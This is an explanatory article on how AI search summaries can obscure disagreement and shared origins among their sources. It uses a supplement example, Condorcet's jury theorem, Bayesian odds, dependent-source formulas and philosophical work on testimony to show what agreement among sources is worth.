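# How AI summaries affect readers' sense of agreement and source independence

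## What an AI summary does with its sources

An AI summary is a short answer that a language model writes from several documents, usually with links to some of them. The most familiar examples are Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary results on many search pages. Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT Search and Perplexity produce similar answers. Among the 12,593 Google searches with a summary in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the median summary was 67 words long, and 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources.

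To fit several documents into 67 words, a model has to leave out most of their content, often including how many sources hold a view, who disagrees, and whether several of them got the view from the same place. Readers need those facts to judge how strong a piece of evidence the sources' agreement is. A patient has good reason to believe a diagnosis that five doctors reached after separate examinations, but much less reason if only one of them did an examination and the other four read that doctor's notes.

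### How a search engine makes a summary

Google describes its process in a current guide for website owners and, in more detail, in a 2023 patent, *Generative summaries for search results*. A patent covers what a company might build, and Search Engine Land's *Google patent describes how the Search Generative Experience works* says only that this one "may" describe the product, which Google later renamed AI Overviews. Still, the patent is consistent with the guide.

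The process begins with retrieval, in which a system searches for and selects the documents the model will read. According to Google, the model first generates several queries related to the user's own. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages from its search index.

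Next the system selects a few of these pages. In the patent, it takes some number of the top results, or the results that meet certain criteria. These can include a page's rank for the query, how often users click on it, how trustworthy its author and domain appear, how recent it is, and how well it suits the user's profile. Two people who type the same query can therefore get summaries of different pages. If the top pages are poor or too similar, the system can add pages from related queries. This helps with variety, but pages with very different wording can still repeat the same press release. Google's tools for other companies work the same way. In Google Cloud's *Get search summaries (Legacy)*, the developer sets how many results go into the summary.

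The model that writes the summary may not receive the full text of each page. In the patent, the system can pass along only a snippet that resembles the query, or a version shortened by another model, so that everything fits within the model's memory limits. This step could remove a line near the bottom of an article that names the study it is based on. The model then processes the pieces together, perhaps with an instruction as plain as "summarize the following content", and produces a single text. That text can quote the documents, paraphrase them, or add material from the model's training that appears in none of them.

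In the patent, the system adds links after it has written the summary. It compares a passage of the summary with a document and links to the document if its content verifies the passage. A link therefore shows that the page supports the statement, but not who first established it. A page that contradicts the statement gets no link at that point in the text, although it may still appear in a general list of sources. The patent's claims provide for a confidence label on parts of the summary, but none of the 22 claims includes a step for tracing where the documents got their information.

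The pages that AI summaries cite usually support the summaries' claims. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) broke summaries from March and April 2026 into 98,020 separate claims and checked each against the pages that the summary cited. Roughly nine claims in ten were supported, while 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages and another 7.0% had no support in the text that the software could retrieve. These errors are a separate problem from the one at issue here, because a summary can match its sources sentence by sentence and still mislead the reader about how far they agree.

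### What a results page leaves to the reader

An ordinary results page lists each source with its own title, site and extract, so a reader can see that a hospital published one page and a shop published another, notice a headline that contradicts the rest, and open that page alongside another. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a change from "navigation", in which people choose from a list of sources, to "synthesis", in which they read one answer in one voice. Xu and colleagues stress that although Google chose what to show in a ranked list, users chose what to read and whom to trust.

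A traditional search results page did not show which sites had copied from which, so a reader who wanted to know had to open the articles and look for the name of the study. But the page at least listed articles the reader could compare. A reader of an AI summary can still scroll down to the search results, but they may not include every source the summary used. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains AI Overviews cited did not appear among the first-page results for the same query.

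Google says in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that it built AI Overviews to present information supported by top web results, with links for people who want a range of perspectives. It acknowledges that responses in AI Mode, a longer and more conversational version of the feature, may reflect an imbalance if the vast majority of the information on the web about a topic takes one view. But that information can come from many separate investigations or from many copies of a single one.

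### Five articles on one question

Suppose someone asks whether a certain supplement improves sleep, and the system retrieves five articles. Four of the five authors write that it does. The fifth writes that it does not, and reports a trial that found no benefit. Five is a realistic number of articles. The patent uses it as an example, and *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a search feature that The Washington Post tested on its readers in late 2024, which gave AI answers that cited up to five articles.

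The four favourable articles could have come about in two ways. In the *four-study case*, each author reports a separate trial, with its own team and volunteers. In the *one-study case*, there was only one favourable trial. A newspaper covered it, a health site rewrote the newspaper's story, a blogger repeated the health site's version, and a shop that sells the supplement quoted the blogger.

| | Articles for | Articles against | Trials for | Trials against |
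|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-study case | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| One-study case | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model now writes, "Research shows that the supplement improves sleep." The sentence fits both cases. A reader couldn't learn from it that a fifth author disagrees, or that the trials are split evenly in the one-study case. Adding four links would not help much, since they would look the same in both cases. A model could write something more careful, but nothing in the steps above requires it to.

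A *primary source* is the study, witness or expert that a claim comes from, and a *secondary source* is an article, post or page that repeats the claim. Sources have a *shared origin* when they draw on the same primary source, data or training. In the one-study case, the newspaper, the health site, the blogger and the shop are all secondary sources with a shared origin.

More exactly, two sources are *independent* if, once we know whether a claim is true, learning what one source says about it doesn't help us predict what the other says. The definition takes the truth as known because independent sources can agree simply by being right, since two good trials of a supplement that works will probably both find that it works. Suppose instead that a reader knows the supplement does not work, and then sees the newspaper report that it does. In the four-study case, the newspaper's mistake doesn't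 help the reader predict what the blogger says, because the blogger relies on another trial. In the one-study case it helps a great deal, because the blogger relies on the same faulty trial and will have repeated its error.

*Evidential weight* is how far a piece of information should move a reader's probability that a claim is true. Four independent trials that agree carry more of it than one such trial. Three repetitions of a trial that the reader already knows about add very little, perhaps some reassurance that the newspaper copied the result correctly. Agreement among separate primary sources is *true consensus*, and agreement among secondary sources that all rest on one primary source is *false consensus*. The word "false" applies to the consensus and not to the claim, since the single trial may well be right. (Psychologists also speak of a "false consensus effect", people's habit of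 overestimating how many others share their opinions, which is a separate matter.)

### How a reader can go wrong

A reader of the sentence about the supplement can miss the disagreement and think all the research agrees. The reader can also miss the shared origin and count four articles as four findings, which is *double counting*. Either mistake makes the reader too confident. In the one-study case, the two mistakes compound each other, and the reader thinks the evidence is unanimous when it is one trial against another.

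A reader who distrusts AI may make the opposite, less discussed mistake of treating the sentence as one chatbot's opinion and giving it hardly any weight, even when four independent trials support it. Wide agreement among independent investigators is some of the best evidence available to a non-expert. Such distrust is common. In Pew Research Center's August 2025 survey, *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 46% of US adults who had come across such summaries had little or no trust in the information. This general answer doesn't prove that people undervalue real agreement when they encounter it, but it makes it plausible that they do.

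General suspicion does not remedy overconfidence, because the sentence is the same whether it rests on one study or four. Discounting it heavily works tolerably well for one study but badly for four, while trusting it is roughly right for four and badly wrong for one. No fixed level of trust works for both, so readers need to know which case they are in, and they have to open the documents to find out.

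### How often people see summaries, and how often they open the sources

Estimates of how many searches produce an AI summary differ widely. Aral and colleagues found that AI answered 67% of their US test queries in 2025, up from 42% in 2024. They ran the same queries in both years, so the rise reflects changes at Google rather than in what people ask. Pew Research Center found summaries in 18% of the real searches it examined from March 2025, and Xu and colleagues found them for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries in spring 2026.

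The kind of query probably explains most of the gap. Many searches are for a particular website, and trending searches often concern breaking news, for which Google withholds summaries. The three counts are much closer for questions. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word in Pew's data, 64.7% of questions in the 2026 audit, and 74% in Aral and colleagues' test, across the seven countries that had AI Overviews from the start.

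*Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports a Pew survey from August 2026 in which 77% of US adults said they come across the summaries at least sometimes, up from 65% a year earlier. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59%. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, people may be noticing them more, or both. Seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, and *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) finds that they often do so to learn more about a story or to find out whether it is true. Someone checking whether a story is true is looking for corroboration, and so has a particular need to know how many separate sources there are.

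Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises users to check important information in more than one place and to click the supporting links. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. Users clicked a link inside the AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

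The 1% may be slightly low, because the researchers matched clicks only to the first three links in each summary. But a desktop page displayed at most three links without a further click, and a phone might display none until the user tapped "Show more". It is less certain that the summaries caused the gap in clicks, since they may tend to appear on the very questions that need no further reading. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but they acknowledge that observational data cannot establish the cause. A randomized field experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen comes closer to doing so. Xu and colleagues report that it found AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. It also found no measurable gain in how users rated the quality of their search. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, uses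 this result to argue against Google's defence of the feature.

Google has changed the links since Pew collected its data. Budaraju announced the changes in May 2026 in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* notes that the changes put more links near the text those links support. By December Google was reporting that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data*, found that most of the sites he checked did not, but warned that they are not a fair sample of the web.

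Neither figure updates Pew's, because a site's click-through rate measures how often people follow links to that one site, not how often people who read a summary open any of its sources. A reader would normally have to open both articles to discover that the newspaper and the blogger relied on the same trial, and in Pew's data only about one visit in a hundred led to a click on even one of the summary's links.

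## How much agreement among independent sources proves

Suppose a reader opens all five articles about the supplement and finds the four-study case, in which separate trials favour the supplement by four to one. How likely is it, given those trials, that the supplement improves sleep? The oldest tool for answering this is a theorem about juries that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

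### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that the votes are independent and that every voter has the same probability, p, of picking the correct option, where p is above one half. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to have a correct majority (with odd group sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. In the supplement example, each article counts as a yes or no vote on whether the supplement works.

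The binomial formula gives the exact figures. The probability that exactly h of n voters are right is

C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h)

where C(n, h) is the number of different sets of h voters one can pick from n. The sum of this expression over every h greater than n/2 is the probability that the majority is right. For five voters with p = 0.6, the probability is 0.346 that exactly three are right, 0.259 that four are, and 0.078 that all five are. The total is 0.683, so the majority is right about 68% of the time, although each voter is right only 60% of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98%.

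Two voters who join an odd-sized group can change the outcome only if one option led by a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right (p = 0.6), the correct option leads by one vote 1.5 times as often as it trails by one. But the newcomers are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, a ratio of 2.25. Because this ratio is larger than 1.5, they correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one, so the larger group is more likely to be right.

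When p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At p = 0.4, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time. The theorem therefore requires p to exceed one half, which is called its *competence condition*. The condition is less strict when there are more than two options. The encyclopedia article *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes a version in which the most popular answer of a very large group is almost certainly right as long as each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one.

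### From the votes to the claim

The theorem gives the probability that a majority will be right before the votes are known, but a reader who already has the votes needs the probability that this particular majority is right. The two can differ widely. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if the count is 51 to 50, that majority has only a 60% chance of being right, because all the votes but one cancel out. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, distinguishes the two probabilities and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the second.

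Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.75. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose each article has a reliability of 0.65, meaning that it gives the right answer 65% of the time, whichever answer that is. If the supplement works, an article will favour it with probability 0.65, and if not, with probability 0.35. Each yes therefore multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and each no divides them by the same number. Since the articles are independent, the reader can apply these factors one after another. With h articles for the claim and k against, the combined likelihood ratio is

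(p / (1 − p))^(h − k)

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) also uses a reliability of 0.65. It does the same calculation on a logarithmic scale, where each independent report adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

The table gives the results for five articles when most of them favour the claim. An even prior means the reader thought the claim equally likely to be true or false before seeing any of the articles. The second column gives the share of cases in which five such articles would split this way, in either direction.

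| Articles for and against | How often five articles divide this way | Probability of the claim, even prior | Probability of the claim, 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 12% | 0.957 | 0.71 |
| 4 to 1 | 36% | 0.865 | 0.42 |
| 3 to 2 | 52% | 0.650 | 0.17 |

Three articles against two provide exactly as much evidence as one article alone. The last column shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior, which Condorcet's formula left out and List restored. If only one supplement in ten does what its sellers claim, a supplement with a four-to-one result in its favour still probably does nothing. In List's courtroom example, jurors are right 60% of the time and one defendant in a thousand is guilty. Guilty votes must then outnumber not-guilty votes by at least 29 to make guilt 99% certain.

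In this formula only the margin h − k counts. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The second vote is stronger evidence because its margin is 14, even though the jury is split nearly evenly. A percentage therefore describes agreement poorly. "80% of sources agree" could mean four articles against one, with odds of about 6 to 1, or forty against ten, with odds of more than 100 million to 1.

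Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, question this reliance on the margin. A reader seldom knows p, but the votes give evidence about it. A unanimous vote suggests that the question was easy for these voters, and a close vote suggests that it was hard. Romeijn and Atkinson therefore start by treating every value of p between one half and 1 as equally likely, then update on the votes. The formula with a fixed p ranks a vote of 56 to 44 above a vote of 10 to 0, because the margin is 12 rather than 10. Their formula gives about 0.88 for the first and 0.9995 for the second. For five articles the change is small, with values of 0.98, 0.89 and 0.66 for the three rows of the table. The margin is thus a decent guide for the handful of documents behind a typical AI summary, but a worse one for large counts.

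Psychologists who model how people learn from opinion counts sometimes use a Bayesian rule from Laplace that follows the proportion of sources that agree. If h of n sources say yes, the rule gives (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.71 for four yeses to one no and 0.79 for forty to ten. The result estimates the share of all such sources that would say yes, and psychologists use it as the probability that the claim is true. That makes sense for a poll about which candidate is ahead, but it is much too cautious for fifty separate tests of the same fact, because independent errors should largely cancel out.

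### What goes missing when only the winner appears

A reader who sees only the sentence "Research shows that the supplement improves sleep", and not the articles, can at best infer that most of the five articles favoured the supplement. List shows that with an even prior and an odd number of voters, someone who knows only which side won should use the jury theorem's figure. For five articles, each with a reliability of 0.65, that figure is about 0.76. It is the average of the three probabilities in the even-prior column, weighted by how often each division occurs.

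Even a reader who reasons perfectly will then be wrong in most cases. A confidence of 0.76 is far too low if the articles were unanimous and too high if they split three to two. A three-to-two split is the most common of the three possible splits, and in that case a reader who assumes that no source disagreed does even worse, believing the claim at 0.957 when the evidence supports 0.65.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, make the same point about people who ask several AI systems one question. With 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the votes. Once the user sees that the vote split eight to six, that probability drops to 0.845. A user is therefore right to trust the answer less after a close vote, but can't make that adjustment when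 shown only the majority's answer.

Disagreement is common even among good sources. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority will be correct in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time. A dissenting source is therefore no sign that the others are unreliable. A long run of summaries on difficult questions with no dissent should make a reader suspect that the summaries are leaving it out or that the sources are not independent.

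### Whether web pages are right more often than not

All of this depends on p, the probability that each source is right. Oktar and Lombrozo, in *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*, classify a count of opinions as higher-order evidence, which bears on a question only indirectly, through how accurate the people counted tend to be. The count alone can't show how accurate they are. Four yeses and one no are just as probable if the supplement works and p is 0.8 as if it doesn't work and p is 0.2. The reader needs some outside reason, such as the sources' record or methods, to think that p is above one half. The same is true of Romeijn and Atkinson's model, because it rules out values below one half from the start.

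There is such a reason for everyday health questions. In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) entered 150 yes-or-no questions into Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and had a language model extract the answer from each page. Many pages gave no clear answer, but 80–90% of those that did were right, so 0.65 is pessimistic by that standard.

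Across the full sets of questions, 50–60% of the top ten search results gave the correct answer. On the few questions that every language model in the study had answered wrongly, only 4–23% did, depending on the set. One such question was whether evening primrose oil helps to treat eczema, which the clinical evidence does not support. These figures count pages with no answer as failures, so they understate p. But where only 4% of pages were correct, p could be above one half only if fewer than 8% of pages gave any answer, and normally 60–70% do. On such a question, more pages of the same kind would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

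An average p of 0.85 can hide these cases. If it held for every question and the pages were independent, a person who took the majority of three answers would be wrong 6% of the time, compared with 15% for someone who trusted the first answer. Fernández-Pichel and his colleagues simulated both kinds of user, and the one who compared three answers made no fewer wrong decisions. This could happen if every page were right on the same 85% of questions and wrong on the other 15%, because the second and third pages would then never help. AI systems show a similar pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority of nine AI judges was right 72% of the time, while the jury theorem predicted about 94%.

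Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that this difficulty affects the whole theory. Voters who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Considering only cases with the same shared evidence restores independence, but in some cases that evidence is misleading, and p falls below one half. They therefore prefer a weaker assumption, that questions on which p is above one half by a given amount are at least as common as questions on which it is below by that amount. Under this assumption, larger groups are still more likely to be right, but they no longer approach certainty. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the share of questions on which the evidence points towards the truth, plus half the share on which it points neither way. In the example with 85% easy questions, no number of pages would raise a reader's accuracy above 85%.

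The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, which some contested questions may lack. Whether a supplement helps people fall asleep faster has a correct answer, but whether it is worth the money may not. If it doesn't, counting the articles on each side measures only how popular each opinion is among people who write articles.

### When some sources are better than others

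So far every article has had the same reliability. If their reliabilities differ, each article gets its own factor, p/(1 − p). Suppose the fifth article, which found no benefit, reports a large and careful trial with a reliability of 0.9. It divides the odds by 9, while the four favourable articles at 0.65 together multiply them by about 11.9. With an even prior, the probability that the supplement works is then 0.57, compared with 0.865 when all five articles have a reliability of 0.65. If the dissenting trial is a poor one, with a reliability of 0.55, the probability is 0.91.

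A simple majority vote ignores these differences in reliability, so it can be less accurate than its best source alone. If one source is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. The best procedure, according to Dietrich and Spiekermann, is a weighted vote that gives more reliable sources more weight. A source that is right half the time gets no weight, and one that is right less often gets negative weight, so its yes is a reason to believe no.

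A source can also be better at recognising one answer than the other. Websites about supplements, for example, plausibly lean towards yes. Suppose each article favours the supplement 80% of the time when it works and rejects it 55% of the time when it doesn't. Both figures are above one half, so the competence condition holds. But a favourable article multiplies the odds that the supplement works by only about 1.8, because these articles often favour supplements that do nothing, while an unfavourable one divides the odds by 2.75. If four articles favour the supplement and one rejects it, the probability that it works is 0.78. If three favour it and two reject it, the probability is 0.43, so the supplement probably doesn't work even though most of the articles favour it. List proves more generally that once sources lean one way, the margin alone no longer determines how strong the evidence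 is, and the reader needs to know how many sources were on each side.

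## What agreement is worth when sources share an origin

The figure of 0.865 for four articles against one holds only in the four-study case. In the one-study case, the three articles that repeat the newspaper's story do not change the odds, because there are only two trials, one on each side. If each trial has a reliability of 0.65, they cancel out. A reader with an even prior ends at 0.5, and a reader with a 10% prior stays at 10% instead of moving to 42%.

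### Sources that are partly independent

Many sets of articles fall between these two cases. Two trials may recruit different volunteers but measure sleep with the same questionnaire, or two reviews may cover overlapping sets of trials. The *effective number of sources* is the number of independent sources that would carry the same weight as a given set of dependent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that each give a numerical estimate, such as how many minutes sooner people fall asleep with the supplement. Suppose the errors in these estimates follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), all with the same variance, and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The effective number of k sources is then

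k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The correlation ρ is 0 when one source's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when the errors always coincide. Four sources with ρ = 0.5 are worth 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent sources.

To see where the 1.6 comes from, suppose each of four estimates has an error variance of 100 (a standard deviation of ten minutes). With ρ = 0.5, half of that variance comes from an error common to all four, perhaps due to a flaw in a shared questionnaire, and half from errors specific to each. Averaging the four estimates reduces the specific part from 50 to 12.5, because separate errors partly cancel, but the common part stays at 50. The average therefore has a variance of 62.5, and 100/62.5 is 1.6. Averaging four independent estimates would have reduced the variance to 25.

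Adding more estimates of the same kind would shrink the peculiar part towards zero but leave the common part unchanged. The variance can't fall below 50, so however many of these sources there are, together they are worth no more than two independent ones. In general, such sources are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones.

| Number of sources | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 | Effective number, ρ = 0.9 |
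|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler describe such ceilings as "remarkably low". Even a correlation of 0.1 between sources, which would be easy to overlook, makes a hundred of them worth about nine independent ones.

The formula is for numerical estimates, and yes-or-no reports are weighted somewhat differently, but it gives a fair idea of the effect in the supplement example. If the four favourable articles count as 1.6 independent ones and the fifth is independent of them, the margin is 0.6 instead of 3, and the probability that the supplement works is a little under 0.6.

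### Juries whose members make the same mistakes

Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent, a premise that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, call "notoriously violated". *Jury Theorems* explains that votes can be dependent even when no voter influences another. Voters who never communicate can still share evidence, concepts or methods, or sit in the same hot and noisy room, and any of these can lead them into the same mistakes. Similarly, four research teams that have never heard of each other will tend to err in the same direction if they all use a questionnaire that makes people overstate how well they slept.

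Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that when votes are correlated, a majority vote is still more likely to be right than the average voter, as long as the average correlation stays below a certain limit. Above that limit, this is not guaranteed. Kaniovski (2008) proves that when jurors' votes are positively correlated, adding jurors can make the jury less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more makes it more accurate.

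Adding sources can make a reader less accurate. In a small example, three sources answer the same 100 questions, and each is right on 65. All three are right on 50 questions, exactly two on 11, exactly one on 23, and none on 16. The correlation between any two sources is 0.5. A reader who goes with the majority is right on 61 questions, four fewer than a reader who trusts a single source, because two wrong sources outvote a correct one on 23 questions, while two correct sources outvote a wrong one on only 11.

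The same correlation can also be fairly harmless. Suppose that on a random half of all questions the three sources copy one answer, which is right 65% of the time, and on the other half they work separately. The correlation is again 0.5, but the majority is now right 68% of the time. The correlation between pairs of sources therefore doesn't determine how accurate their majority is. Kaniovski calculates the highest and lowest accuracy that a given degree of dependence allows.

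As more sources join this second group, the majority's accuracy rises towards a limit of 82.5%. This is the average of nearly 100% on the half where they work separately and 65% on the half where they copy. The result fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's general conclusion that, under realistic assumptions, large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". Their theorem is related to one Ladha proved in 1993 for interchangeable voters, whose votes have the same joint probabilities in any order.

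### How a unanimous series can rest on two tests

Reports can lose their value even when every author has independent evidence. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens through an *information cascade*, which can form when people decide one after another and each sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

Suppose reviewers test the supplement in turn. Each reviewer runs a private test with a reliability of 0.65, reads the verdicts already published, and publishes whichever verdict then seems more likely. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own test.

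1. Maya's test favours the supplement, so she publishes a yes.
2. Tom's test favours it too, and he publishes a yes. Had his test gone the other way, the evidence would have been balanced and he would have published a no, so later reviewers can infer that both tests were favourable.
3. Ines's test finds no benefit. She infers two favourable tests from the two verdicts, which outweigh her one, and publishes a yes.
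4. Omar realises that Ines would have published a yes whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her verdict. Like her, he has two favourable tests to set against his own, and he too publishes a yes regardless. Every later reviewer is in the same position.

A hundred yes verdicts still give a reader the evidence of only two tests, which puts the probability that the supplement works at 0.775. If it does nothing, about 65% of the later reviewers will have found no benefit in their own tests, but none will have reported it. Cascades in this example settle on the wrong answer 22% of the time, whereas the majority of a hundred published test results would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

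The problem arises because the reviewers publish verdicts without results, not because any of them reasons badly. If Ines had published her result with her verdict, Omar would have seen two favourable tests and one unfavourable one, and his own test could again have made a difference.

### Whether a follower adds anything

Philosophers disagree about how to treat an opinion taken from someone else. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a novice should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from the followers' opinions.

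Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show why. If X reports that a claim is true and Y reports the same, the ratio for the two reports together is

[P(X | true) / P(X | false)] × [P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)]

Here P(Y | X, true) is the probability that Y makes the report, given that X has made it and the claim is true. The left-hand fraction is the weight of X's report alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y adds. A blind follower repeats X's report with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the right-hand fraction is 1 and the total doesn't change. The same holds if Y repeats X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

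When Y repeats X's report, Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to repeat the report when it is true than when it is false. Y can meet this condition by having separate evidence, as a second eyewitness or experimenter does. Y can also start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree after finding that they fail. Goldman counts this as partial independence, which is enough to give Y's agreement some weight.

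Coady (2007) replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, sets out the positive side of the case and finds it persuasive. A follower may have *meta-expertise*, the ability to recognise who knows a subject. Most climate scientists could rely on a few colleagues for a particular result and still be good judges of which colleagues deserve that reliance. Their acceptance of this group's claims over a rival's is then evidence, even if they have never tested the claims.

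How much such a choice is worth depends on how well the follower chooses. Suppose half of all trials are good and give the right answer 80% of the time, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. A journalist can't tell whether a supplement works, but she has some idea of what a good trial looks like, so she covers 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. A favourable trial that she covers has a 70% chance of being right, compared with 65% for one picked at random. If a second journalist independently makes the same kind of judgement and covers the same trial, the chance rises to 74%. No number of such journalists could raise it above 80%, because even good trials are wrong 20% of the time.

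These journalists also satisfy Goldman's condition. Good trials produce true results more often, so a journalist who selects them is more likely to repeat a true result than a false one. An informed follower is therefore not a non-discriminating reflector, and Goldman and Coady disagree less than they first appear to.

Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, in an argument that Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out and then answers. She distinguishes a person who merely parrots a source from one who relies on it autonomously, "critically assessing its reliability, monitoring for defeaters" (reasons to give up a belief). The autonomous person can answer for what she says because she has grounds for trusting the source. Lackey argues that this person's agreement generally does count, even though her belief depends entirely on the source. She accepts that a parrot's agreement is worthless, but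 attributes this to the parrot's irrationality, so she sees no need for a special rule about dependence.

Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the way they strut, and one person judges it by their head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When the millions call a chicken male and the one person calls it female, an onlooker has no reason to favour either answer. The millions of judgments count as one because they all come from the same method and were certain to agree. Researchers who share a faulty questionnaire are in a similar position, because their errors are not independent, however careful they are.

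Barnett therefore asks whether a reader who knew the source's opinion could have been certain that the follower would agree. If so, the agreement adds nothing. A student who copies an answer and double-checks it, but never changes a copied answer, adds no more than one who copies blindly. An unpredictable follower can also be useless, though. Barnett gives the example of a student who rolls a die, reverses his neighbour's answer on a six, and copies it otherwise. Nobody can be certain what he will write, but someone who already knows the neighbour's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six.

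### Two journalists and a press release

Suppose a university issues a press release about a favourable trial with a reliability of 0.65. One journalist copies the release. Another reads the study, rings a statistician and drops the story if she finds the result is wrong. The table gives Goldman's right-hand fraction for both journalists, for one who copies only some releases, and for the one who selects good trials. The last column gives the probability that the claim is true after the reader has seen both the trial and the story, assuming an even prior.

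| Journalist | Runs the story if the result is true | Runs it if the result is false | Factor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every release | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.65 |
| Copies four releases in ten at random | 40% | 40% | 1 | 0.65 |
| Selects good trials but doesn't check the result | 65% | 51% | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Checks the study and catches half of all false results | 100% | 50% | 2 | 0.79 |

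The two who copy are Goldman's reflectors, and the one who selects good trials is the follower Coady has in mind. Lackey's distinction separates the journalist who checks from those who copy, and it makes a large difference here. A check that catches half of all false results is worth slightly more than a second, independent trial of the same reliability, which would give 0.775. But a check that catches only one false result in ten gives 0.67, barely more than copying. How much a journalist's story adds therefore depends on how often her check would have caught a false result.

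Likewise, a journalist who has to correct mistakes under her own name has a reason to check her story, and she deserves more trust to the extent that this makes her less likely to publish something false. The research on workplace rumours that Alexandra discusses fits this account. Such rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so as they spread, probably because colleagues can check them and because anyone who passes on a false one risks a reputation for unreliability. Alexandra rejects Coady's more general claim that most rumours deserve more belief the further they travel, because a group with shared false beliefs will find a false rumour plausible and pass it on.

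Readers usually don't know what kind of journalist wrote an article. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. He allows that scientists may deserve a presumption of partial independence, since they are expected to criticise one another. Extending that presumption to a blogger or a shop that sells the supplement would be generous. When articles of unknown origin make the same claim about the same product, Goldman's caution seems the better starting point, and a reader can relax it after finding a second trial or an outside expert's comment.

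### What a summary must preserve

Oktar and Lombrozo point out that the same average can come from many different distributions of opinion. The four-study and one-study cases show a similar weakness in counting articles. To weigh the agreement, a reader needs to know how many separate origins the articles have, which side each origin supports, how reliable each is, and how they are linked.

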